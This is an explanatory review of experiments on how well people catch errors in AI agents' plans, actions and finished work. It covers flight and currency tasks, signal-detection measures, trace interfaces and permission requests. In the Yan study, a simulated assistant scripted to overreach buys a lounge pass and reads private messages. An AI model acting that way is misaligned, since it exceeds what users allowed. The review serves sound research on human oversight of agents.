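# How incentives affect human detection of errors in AI agent plans and actions

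## What does checking an AI agent's work involve, and how is it measured?

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built on a large language model, that plans a task and carries it out through actions such as clicks, payments or changes to code. Agents make mistakes, so the companies that offer them commonly ask a person to review the plan or to approve certain actions before they happen. This reviewer may be a customer using a travel assistant, an employee, or a crowdworker whom a researcher pays by the task. Review protects people only if the reviewer notices when something is wrong. Experiments can test whether bonuses, penalties or personal responsibility make reviewers notice more errors, but interpreting the results requires attention to how noticing was measured.

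### From request to booking

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) used the booking of a return flight in an experiment with 248 people. The user mentions an important meeting next Wednesday, then asks for a morning flight from London to Amsterdam tomorrow and a flight home tomorrow night. Before acting, the agent proposes a list of steps, called a plan. This plan has four steps: search for the outbound flight, book it, search for the return flight, and book it. Each step includes details such as the cities, the date and the time of day. The agent then turns each step into one action, either a search using those details or a booking with a flight number and a cabin class.

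The agent got this particular task right. Suppose it had not, and take the places where a person could have stepped in.

The earliest thing a person can check is the plan. Participants who could edit the plan could rewrite, add, delete or split steps. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name that also shows an editable list of steps and starts work only once the user accepts it. Commercial products offer something similar. According to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, the user can ask for changes to the plan in another message, then tap "Confirm" or "Decline" for each task, or "Confirm all".

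The third step of the flight plan could read "search for return flights, Amsterdam to London, Wednesday evening." The cities and time of day are right, and the request did mention Wednesday, but the user wanted to come home tomorrow. A real plan in the same experiment had a similarly subtle flaw. The user had asked for two currency transactions, and the plan listed both under a single step. Since the agent turned each step into one action, it bought the euros but never sold the dollars.

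The user can next check the agent's work at each action. In a study by He and colleagues, some participants saw every action on a card before it ran and could let it proceed, send feedback, or specify a different action by hand. Few people would tolerate reviewing every click and scroll, so Magentic-UI sorts actions by whether they can be undone. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, scrolling never does, and a second language model decides whether doubtful cases, such as clicking a button, need it. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, lets the user choose between approving each action and having actions approved automatically. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI promised that the agent would request permission before "actions of consequence".

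Travel companies tend to require human approval when an agent buys, but not when it searches. Jo Lai of Hopper Technology Solutions told the trade publication PhocusWire that an agent can search for flights and fill a cart as read-only work, but that many partners want explicit human authorization once it books or pays. This spares reviewers a lot of tedious checking, but they may first encounter a search error inside a booking request, where it is harder to see.

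Suppose the card proposes booking an economy seat and gives the flight number. The flight number and route are correct, but the plane leaves at 12:40 and the user asked for a morning flight. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to look the flight up in the search results. The time and effort this takes is the checking cost. The experiment's trip-planning task had a similar error. The agent tended to pick, from a set of proposed itineraries, one that did not match the request, and reviewers could notice this only by going back to the request.

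Last comes the result. Magentic-UI's users can trace what the agent did at each step or ask follow-up questions about the final answer. For the flight, the user might find two booking confirmations, which is the expected number, and not notice that both are for the outbound leg. Something close to this happened in a task about a broken television, where the agent submitted the same repair request twice. Finding an error at this stage is still worth something, but the payment has gone through and the remedy is a cancellation. (The agent in these examples ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, long since superseded. A current agent's mistakes are probably less crude, which would make them harder to spot.)

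An error in an agent's plan can also carry over into its actions. If the plan wrongly puts the return flight on Wednesday, the agent will search for Wednesday flights and book one. Both actions match the plan, so a reviewer can find the mistake only by checking against the original request. This problem does not arise when someone checks a batch of unrelated labels or answers, and most of the research on incentives uses tasks of that kind.

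Checking an agent's work also involves acting on the problems one notices. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, separates monitoring (awareness of what the system is doing and where the risks lie) from intervention (the means to stop, override or modify it). Experiments usually record only what the reviewer did, so the data do not distinguish a participant who felt uneasy about the 12:40 flight but approved it from one who approved it without unease.

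### Counting what a reviewer catches

Each item that a reviewer judges, whether a plan, an action or an answer, is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts it or flags it, so there are four possible outcomes. Flagging a wrong item is a detection, which much of the literature calls a hit. Accepting a wrong item is a miss. Flagging or changing a correct item is a false alarm, and accepting a correct item is the right decision. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four outcomes for people who check figures that an AI has supposedly extracted from company reports, but calls a miss an undercorrection and a false alarm an overcorrection.

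The detection rate is the share of wrong items that the reviewer flags or corrects. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer flags or changes. Each rate has its own denominator, which matters when most items are correct. If 10 of 100 actions are wrong, a reviewer who approves all 100 without reading them is 90% accurate but has a detection rate of zero.

Three more careful reviewers of the same 100 actions might do as follows.

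| Reviewer | Wrong actions flagged (of 10) | Correct actions flagged (of 90) | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Flags sparingly | 5 | 4 | 91% | 50% | 4% |
| Flags readily | 8 | 18 | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Has the sharper eye | 8 | 4 | 94% | 80% | 4% |

The reviewer who caught eight errors out of ten has lower accuracy than the one who caught none. Whether that ranking makes sense depends on the consequences of false alarms and misses. If a false alarm means ten seconds of rereading and a miss means a lost airfare, the reviewer who caught eight is far more useful.

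Accuracy also depends on the error rate, the share of the AI's items that are wrong. Beck and colleagues scored participants on seven items, four of which contained an error. A participant who accepted everything would have been 43% accurate, compared with 90% for the same behaviour in the example above. Accuracy figures from experiments with different error rates are therefore hardly comparable.

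Overreliance is a narrower idea than a miss. He et al. define it as misuse of AI assistance when the AI is wrong or performs worse than the human would. A traveller who accepts the Wednesday return, but would never have chosen Wednesday without help, has relied too much on the agent. If another traveller accepts a ticket that an obscure fare rule makes invalid, and would have bought the same ticket without help, that is a miss but not overreliance, because the agent did not make the decision worse. To measure overreliance strictly, an experimenter has to know how people perform without the AI, but many studies report misses and call them overreliance.

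A further complication is that agent studies often score the outcome instead of the reviewer's judgement. He et al. graded the final plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the executed actions gave the right result. They also asked participants whether they trusted the plan, and counted trust as calibrated when a participant trusted a plan with the top grade or distrusted one with a lower grade. For a flawed plan, the calibration score is the share of participants who distrusted it, so it can serve as a rough proxy for the detection rate. The proxy is rough because a participant may distrust a plan for the wrong reason, or notice a problem but be unable to fix it.

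### Seeing better or flagging more

The third reviewer in the table catches considerably more errors than the second, but that doesn't mean the third is better at spotting them.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1950s to study decisions from uncertain evidence, explains why. Each action seems wrong to the reviewer to some degree, from not at all to glaringly. Wrong actions seem more wrong on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, so some correct actions look worse than some wrong ones. Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups appear to the reviewer. The criterion, or response bias, is how wrong an action must seem before the reviewer flags it. A reviewer who lowers the criterion will catch more errors but also flag more correct actions, without getting better at telling the two apart.

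The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"), which equals z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate). The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The measure of the criterion is c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. In the table, the reviewer who flags sparingly and the one who flags readily both have a d′ of about 1.7. They differ only in their criteria, which are about 0.85 and 0 respectively. The last reviewer has a d′ of about 2.5 and so is better than the other two at telling errors from correct work.

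The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar case from memory research, where people say whether they have seen a face before. One person recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but mistakes half of the new ones for old. Both have a d′ of 2, although their overall scores of 84% and 74% correct seem to suggest a clear difference in memory.

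Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, recommend this framework for studying people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applies it in two online experiments on how well people validate information that an AI has extracted. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, provide an especially clear example of a moving criterion, with language models as the reviewers. Five models audited recommendations that came with more or less detailed accounts of how another model had supposedly checked its work. The auditors rejected at least 99% of the flawed recommendations at every level of detail. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Counting only the errors caught would have missed this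 change. People may or may not react to such accounts in the same way.

This distinction matters when studying incentives. If a bonus raises the detection rate from 50% to 80%, reviewers may have read more closely, or they may have started flagging anything that looked slightly odd. The false-alarm rate distinguishes the two explanations. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a test that scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion. However, flagging more is not always a fault, because the best criterion depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is. Payoffs should therefore, in principle, shift the criterion.

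The measures have a weakness in small experiments. If a reviewer catches four errors out of four, the detection rate is 100% and z becomes infinite. A standard remedy, which Peh and colleagues also describe, adds one half to the number of errors caught and one to the number of errors present, and does the same for false alarms. But this can mislead. It gives the reviewer who approved all 100 actions unread a d′ of about 0.85, which would suggest some ability to tell right from wrong actions. Many experiments give each participant only a handful of wrong items, and a d′ based on so few is suspect.

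### What the incentives are

He and colleagues offered all their participants the same bonus, £0.05 for every high-quality plan and every correct result, so their data cannot show what the bonus did. Experiments that do vary the incentive mostly have people check labels, answers or advice. They draw on seven arrangements:

- Flat pay: the reviewer receives the same sum however good the judgements are.
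- Accuracy bonus: the reviewer earns extra for correct judgements.
- Prize for the top performers: only the best earn extra, as when Beck and colleagues offered £0.75 to the most accurate 10%.
- Penalty: the reviewer loses money for a wrong judgement.
- Targeted bonus: the extra pay applies only to items where the experimenter expects human checking to add most.
- Pay for seeded errors caught: the reviewer earns a reward for flagging known errors that someone planted on purpose, which guarantees something to find even when the AI is rarely wrong.
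- Being held responsible: the reviewer has to justify the decision or answer for its consequences, with or without money at stake.

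## Do people notice plausible errors when they review an agent's plan and actions?

The flight booking in the previous section comes from an experiment in which most people did not notice the errors. He and colleagues gave participants six everyday tasks, three of which came with a flawed plan. Among participants who could read the plan but not change it, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan, and they trusted the correct plans about as often.

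### How the experiment worked

He et al. recruited 347 people through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants, and kept 248. They excluded everyone who failed an attention check and four people who produced more than three low-quality plans. The rest were at least paying attention, so carelessness alone does not explain much of the results below.

Each participant worked under one of four conditions, which combined two ways of planning with two ways of execution:

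- Automatic planning, automatic execution (63 people): the agent wrote the plan and carried it out, and the participant could change neither.
- Automatic planning, user-involved execution (64 people): the plan was fixed, but the participant approved or corrected each action before it ran.
- User-involved planning, automatic execution (61 people): the participant could edit the plan, and then the agent carried it out alone.
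- User-involved planning, user-involved execution (60 people): the participant could do both.

The tasks came from UltraTool, a collection of planning problems for language-model agents. Participants had to exchange currency, repay a credit card, book a television repair, set a weekly alarm, book the return flight to Amsterdam and arrange a week in Japan. The agent acted on mock services that the researchers had built, so no real money moved.

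The researchers used a five-point scale to grade plans. A grade 1 plan leaves out part of the request. A grade 2 plan covers the request but breaks the agent's format rules, which He and colleagues call a grammar error. A grade 3 plan has at least one step that aims at the wrong action. A grade 4 plan has the right actions, but some details are missing or wrong. Only grade 5 counts as high quality.

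Participants then answered a yes-or-no question about whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. Answers scored 1 if they were calibrated, meaning yes for a plan with grade 5 or no for any other plan, and 0 if they were miscalibrated. A second question asked about trust in the execution. Participants scored 1 if they trusted a correct result or distrusted a wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

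Participants averaged 0.50 on the plans. Three plans were correct and three were flawed, so trusting every plan or tossing a coin would also give an average of 0.5.

### Trust in good and bad plans

The two groups with fixed plans give the clearest view of detection, because everyone in them judged the same six plans. Their calibrated trust was between 0.03 and 0.21 on the flawed plans and between 0.81 and 0.97 on the correct ones, because most participants answered yes whether or not the plan was flawed.

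| Task | Plan grade | Trusted the plan (automatic execution) | Trusted the plan (user-involved execution) | Correct results when the agent worked alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 89% | 80% | 0% |
| Card repayment | 3 | 79% | 89% | 78% |
| Television repair | 3 | 90% | 97% | 44% |
| Weekly alarm | 5 | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Return flight | 5 | 87% | 84% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 81% | 6% |

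Averaged over both groups, participants distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the correct ones. If we count distrust as flagging, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, so d′ is roughly zero. The criterion c is about 1.1, which means participants objected only when a plan looked very wrong to them. These are group averages over only six plans, so the exact values deserve little weight. But across all four groups, He and colleagues also found almost no relation between a plan's grade and participants' trust in it (a correlation of 0.06, where 1 is a perfect relation).

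He and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.72 between plan grade and calibrated trust, and take it as a sign that people calibrate better when the plan is good. That interpretation is too generous, because if nearly everyone trusts nearly every plan, their trust counts as "calibrated" whenever the plan is good, and the scoring alone produces a high correlation.

### The currency exchange: one transaction lost

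In the currency task, the account holder wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan had two main steps. The first was to log in, and the second, headed "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", contained an indented block for each transaction. Each block had the right currency and amount and ended by confirming that the transaction had gone through.

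The agent took only one action for each main step of this plan, so it logged in, bought the euros and stopped, even though the plan seems complete when read as ordinary English. To prevent this, a participant had to split the second step in two, using a button on the editing screen.

Few participants noticed the errors. Of those who could edit the plan, 10% got a correct result when the agent then worked alone, and 13% did when they also supervised its actions. The plan's average grade rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in the first group and 2.4 in the second. These increases are about as large as they would be if one in eight or ten participants had fully repaired the plan and the rest had left it unchanged.

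Nobody with a fixed plan got a correct result. Even the 64 people who saw each action before it ran could not, because the interface had no way to add a step once execution had begun. When asked about the execution, 44% of this group distrusted it, as did 48% of those who had watched the agent work alone. Since all these results were wrong, the figures can serve as rough detection rates for the finished work. The same two groups' detection rates for the plan were 20% and 11%, respectively.

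People noticed the lost transaction much more often after the agent had acted than when they reviewed its plan. This is probably because a reviewer who asked for two transactions and sees one only has to count, whereas finding the same flaw in the plan requires knowing what the agent will do with an indented block. Even after the agent had acted, about half of the participants missed the error. The other half noticed it too late to do anything about it, since in a real bank the euros would already have been bought.

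### The trip to Japan: a good plan and a wrong choice

The travel request asked for a trip from 1 to 7 October with seven sights and activities, including Tokyo Disneyland, Mount Fuji and a visit to the deer park in Nara on 4 October. Hotels could cost no more than 10,000 yen a night. The agent's plan, which received the top grade, was to draw up several itineraries, show them to the user, ask the user to choose one, and then book the hotels.

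When the agent carried out the plan, it chose the route itself. It picked route 1, although route 2 fitted the request, and then booked hotels for route 1. Without human involvement, only 6% of runs ended correctly.

Participants who supervised the execution could stop this. The proposed action showed little more than a tool name and "route-1", so they had to compare the itineraries with the request to judge whether it was right. Supervision raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23% when the plan was fixed, and from 3% to 22% when participants could also edit it. This was the only task on which involvement in the execution changed the results by a statistically significant amount.

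Supervision helped, but more than three quarters of the supervised trips still came out wrong. Not all of these were missed errors. A participant may have noticed the bad route and failed to correct it, or the agent may have failed at some other step. He and colleagues say that some participants did not notice the conflict with the request, but we cannot tell from the result alone who overlooked it and who tried to fix it and failed.

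The judgements of people who watched the agent work alone are easier to interpret. Their calibrated trust in the execution was 0.37. Since 94% of their results were wrong, they must have distrusted between 33% and 39% of the wrong trips, depending on how many of the correct ones they trusted. They trusted the remaining 60% or more, even though they could compare the finished itinerary with the request.

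This task also shows a limit of reviewing plans, since a reviewer can correctly approve a plan and the agent can still make errors when carrying it out. Across the whole experiment, 235 of the 717 cases with a top-grade plan, about a third, ended in a wrong result. Nearly half of these failures came from a wrong detail in an action, such as the choice of route, and almost all the others came from the agent failing to produce a valid action.

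### What people did when they could intervene

Most participants were willing to intervene. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. Of the 124 who supervised the execution, 114 changed at least one action, and they typed in a replacement action 445 times.

Much of this effort was misdirected. When people could edit the three correct plans, the average grade for each fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The decline was largest for the alarm task. The user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday, except that Thursday's should move to 8:00 in the evening, and the agent's plan handled this correctly. The agent succeeded 95% of the time on its own, but only 75% of the time after participants had edited the plan.

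Two features of that task may have invited bad edits, though this is a guess. The first step of the plan was headed "Set the alarm for every day", and only the line beneath it gave the correct days, Monday to Friday. Moving a morning alarm to the evening also looks like a mistake, although the user asked for it. A reviewer looking for errors could easily have "corrected" either one. Such an edit would be a false alarm in the sense of the previous section, and would have broken something that worked.

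The television repair plan had the opposite problem. Its last step was to notify the user, but the agent had no action for doing so and submitted the repair request again instead. The correct fix was to delete that step. Deletion was the most common edit, yet the plan's average grade fell from 3.0 to 2.7 in one editing group and 2.9 in the other. Deleting a step also removed everything listed under it, so deleting the wrong step could remove necessary details.

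The following table gives the share of correct results in all four conditions.

| Task | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Card repayment | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Weekly alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Return flight | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
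| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Full involvement beat no involvement by two percentage points, which is not a statistically significant difference. The net gain was small because people corrected some errors but also spoiled some work that had been correct. Those who took part in both stages gained 13 points on the currency exchange, 8 on the television repair and 16 on the trip to Japan, but lost 3 on the card repayment, 13 on the alarm and 8 on the flight.

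He and colleagues also ran a comparison that excluded cases where editing had lowered the plan's grade, and in it full involvement reached 58%. This result reflects how well people supervise the execution when editing hasn't made the plan worse, not the overall benefit of human review, because in practice nobody can remove the bad edits afterwards.

Participants who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who supervised the execution reported more effort. Involvement also lowered their confidence in whichever stage they had worked on, the plan or the execution. But their trust became no better calibrated at either stage, meaning they were no better at telling when the plan or the execution was wrong.

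### Were these really plausible errors?

He and colleagues think the plans misled people because they looked right. Each had a clear numbered structure and covered most of the request. One participant wrote that the plans "look nice" and left no room for improvement. Another found planning hard and mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine", but admitted that a couple had clearly needed another look.

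*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) compared the plans users prefer with the plans that help them, and found that preferences did not accurately predict helpfulness. Users did about equally well with plans they had liked and plans they had disliked. Their preferences followed surface features such as brevity and similarity to the question. This result is about preferences rather than missed errors, but it makes it more believable that a tidy plan can lead people to trust it more than they should.

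However, the flaws in this experiment were unusual because reviewers had to know how the agent worked internally to spot them, whereas anyone can catch a return flight on the wrong day by rereading the request. The currency plan was wrong only because of the rule that one main step becomes one action. The tutorial had explained this rule and participants could look it up again, but anyone who had forgotten it would have had no reason to object to the plan. The card plan lacked a step for finding a credit card's full number from its last five digits, and the television plan contained a step that no tool could carry out.

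The figure of 79% to 97% therefore measures something narrower than it seems to, and it doesn't show that nine people in ten would approve the Wednesday flight. The trip to Japan is the only one of the six tasks where the main error, which was in an action, conflicted with the user's own words. Participants were also poor at detecting that error, but a single task with a long and fussy request is weak evidence of a general rate.

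Another problem is that the trust question was about the outcome, but the score depended on the plan's grade, which did not always match the outcome. The card plan had grade 3, so participants who trusted it counted as miscalibrated. Yet the agent working alone completed that task correctly 78% of the time, so "yes" was a sensible answer. Participants who trusted the Japan plan counted as well calibrated, though it led to a correct trip in only 6% of runs.

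Comparing trust directly with results, without using the grades, still shows little relationship between them. In the fully automatic condition, the currency exchange and the trip to Japan almost never succeeded, yet on average 85% of participants trusted those plans. The alarm and the flight almost always succeeded, and about 90% trusted those. This comparison is also a bit unfair to the participants, since nothing in the Japan plan showed that the agent would later choose badly. The currency exchange is the only task where the plan contained an error that a reviewer could have found and that always ruined the result if left uncorrected.

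The yes-or-no format also does not record how doubtful a person was or which step caused the doubt. Participants distrusted correct plans as often as flawed ones, so it is quite possible that hardly any of the distrust came from finding the actual flaw.

Risk and plan quality are also confounded. In a pilot study, nine people rated how risky it would be to rely on the agent for various tasks. The three tasks that He and colleagues chose from the riskier half all had flawed plans, and the three from the safer half all had correct ones. Comparing flawed with correct plans therefore also means comparing tasks about money and repairs with tasks about alarms and travel. This confound probably does not explain why detection was low, because participants who saw more risk in a task tended to trust its plan less. The riskier subject matter should therefore have increased distrust of the flawed plans,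 if it had any effect.

Other features of the set-up make it hard to say how far the results apply outside the laboratory. Participants were checking a made-up person's request, so they had to learn from the screen what a real traveller would already know. A real traveller would also lose real money by missing an error. For both reasons, real travellers might detect errors better. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study and had just completed a tutorial on editing plans, so they were probably more inclined to look for faults than a busy customer would be.

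The age of the model is another limitation. Participants today might trust an agent more, and with better reason. Later studies have used newer agents. The difficulty of judging an action like "route-1" without going back to the request is less likely to have changed.

### What the bonus could and could not do

He and colleagues paid participants £8.10 an hour and expected the study to take half an hour. Each £0.05 bonus was therefore worth about 22 seconds' pay. Someone with a high-quality plan and a correct result on all six tasks could earn an extra £0.60. The researchers considered the whole reward enough to make people act as they would in real life, and cited earlier studies with similar bonuses. They did not test this, since no participants worked without the bonus or with a larger one.

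The bonus also did not reward participants for answering the trust question correctly, so the high rates of trust in flawed plans come from people who had no financial incentive to get that answer right. In the fully automatic condition, participants could influence neither the plan nor the result, so their bonus depended entirely on the agent. When only the plan was fixed, they could earn more by correcting actions, but not by judging the plan well.

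When the bonus depended on catching an error, participants had to both find and repair the error to earn it. In the currency task, 10% to 13% of participants who could edit the plan ended with a correct result. In the Japan trip task, 22% to 23% of those who could correct the actions ended with a correct result. Participants therefore often failed despite the small bonus. Comparing the four conditions can't show whether the bonus reduced failure, because the conditions differed both in what participants could do and in what the bonus could reward.

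*User Interaction Dataset for CHI 2025 paper "Plan-Then-Execute"* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) makes the code, data and interfaces public. Another team could use them to rerun the same six tasks, offering different sums to different groups and paying for correct judgements of the plan as well as correct results.

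## What have later studies of agent supervision found?

In the experiment by He and colleagues, people distrusted only about 13% of the flawed plans. Reviewers did better in later experiments, catching roughly 40% to 60% of an agent's errors in most of them. But He and colleagues asked people whether they trusted a plan, while in most of the later experiments people judged a finished result or decided whether an action could go ahead. People probably look harder for errors when they have been given the job of judging.

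### Errors in finished work

Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype with the editable plan, keeps a trace of each run that lists the planned steps and every action, with summaries and browser screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can find errors by reading a trace. They ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm who already knew about agents.

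In the third study, an agent running on GPT-5 had already answered eight questions that required web research. Four answers were wrong, and nobody had planted the errors. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the browser freely. They judged half the answers with the ordinary trace and half with a new interface. The published averages imply that, with the ordinary trace, they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) and rejected 2 of 24 correct ones (8%). That gives a d′ of about 1.5, so they could distinguish correct answers from wrong ones to some extent.

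Such errors can be small, as in an aquarium task from the first study. Participants ran the agent themselves and asked it how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two people noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but said "I'm just gonna trust it" and let it continue.

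In the two later studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Many had checked whatever was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found similar results with programmers. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python worked on six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic tests. Participants had to pass these tests before handing in their work, and the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functionality. They fixed 28 of the 71 planted defects, or 39%. A lower criterion alone could not raise this figure, because becoming more suspicious does not fix a defect.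 The figure slightly understates detection, because in four cases participants recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 cases:

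- In six cases, they relied on the compulsory tests alone.
- In 23 cases, they made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its code.
- In 40 cases, they tested or inspected something that the requirements gave them reason to worry about. This produced evidence of the defect 35 times, but in five of those cases they did not realise what the evidence meant.
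- In the remaining two cases, they fixed the defect without a targeted test.

Most failures therefore came after people had made some effort to check. So a bonus could lead people to check more without leading them to the right check.

Participants rarely sensed that they had missed something, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

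The overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the refund defect 75% of the time, but only one in twelve fixed a scheduling defect in which the code merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than".

### Actions that need permission

A permission request gives the reviewer a chance to stop an error before it does harm. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied how 113 people in the United States who did not work in software handled such requests. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, an airport trip and some tidying up afterwards.

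The script contained the same 18 actions for every participant. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks. They included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages. Every request described the action in plain language, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved, so participants could see what the action would do without looking anything up.

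One group decided on every action. In a second group, a language model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. People in the third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information.

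| Who decides | People | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when a request appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Model first, then participant | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Participant's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

Participants seldom blocked useful work. Necessary actions went ahead 94% of the time in the first group and 97% in the second, and Yan also reports a high rate for the third.

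Rules gave weaker protection mainly because participants rarely used them to decide in advance what the agent could do. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach actions referred back to them. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group.

The comparison was not fully randomized, because Yan added people to the third group after random assignment had ended. The randomly assigned participants alone gave a similar result. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the first and third groups remained statistically significant. The approval rates in the last column also cover different requests, because no request appeared when a rule of "allow" or "never" applied.

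People can approve overreach because they want it, not because they missed it. In the first group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the overreach. A fairer test compares people's approvals with their own standards. Before the simulated day, participants had said what an assistant should do in eight example situations. In the group with rules, 56 requests for overreach matched an example to which the person had answered "never", and people approved 24 of them (43%). Some may have changed their minds once they saw the details, and others may have approved the requests without considering them.

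None of the studies in this section reports how often people approve requests from a commercial agent in ordinary use. An approval rate would be hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent's requests were wrong. Yan's first group approved about 73% of all the requests it received, in a simulation where more than a third of the actions were overreach.

### Watching an agent work

Some agents also let the user watch and interrupt. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied this kind of supervision using dark patterns. These are interface designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that agrees to data sharing. The researchers built imitation shopping, social media and video sites with one dark pattern each. The 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's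 browsing agent, for another eight. They could pause a recording, let it play on to show approval, or skip it to show disagreement.

Supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on ten of the sixteen designs, equally often on four and less often on two. According to the paper's text, supervision helped on fourteen, but that is true only if the four ties count. Much of this advantage came from Operator itself. In an earlier test without supervisors, it avoided the manipulation on eleven of the designs and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five.

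The five designs where Operator had stopped are more informative about the supervisors. The supervisors avoided 82% of the trick questions and 80% of the harmful default settings, but only 50% of the forced disclosures, 33% of the hidden information and 25% of the unnecessary registrations. Each design had only about eleven supervisors, so these percentages are rough.

Many supervisors succeeded without recognising the manipulation, because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Since every site contained a dark pattern, the experiment could not measure how often they would have stopped an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

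Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention to what it did. Several participants looked only at the product it had selected or the tab it had opened, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Participants said they had not noticed a dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of the tasks they did themselves. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and thirteen had to guess why it had made a choice. People who see only what the agent did can judge whether a step looks reasonable, but will struggle to tell whether the agent passed over a better option.

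### What made errors easier to find

Long traces tire people out, so summaries might help. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three kinds: a flowchart of the agent's main steps, a short text with claims linked to screenshots, and a checklist of what had to be true for the answer to be right and what the agent had assumed.

Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each format came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap, but the order is believable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow, and a process can look sensible even when one step is wrong, whereas a checklist directs the reader back to the request. The checklist was also the slowest format, at about nine minutes per wrong answer, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the linked text.

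For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace. Each requirement had a tick, a question mark or a cross, and clicking on it led to the relevant actions and screenshots. Reviewers could see the agent's actions grouped by goal as well as in the order they happened. When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. But they caught the same number of errors, 13 of 24. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because nobody rejected a correct answer with the new trace. With twelve participants, even the time saving could be due to chance.

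The new interface also raised people's confidence in the wrong answers they accepted, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The green ticks may have contributed, because the researchers added them by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. Checking seems to have become a little quicker, but the detection rate did not rise, which suggests that lack of time was not the reviewers' only problem.

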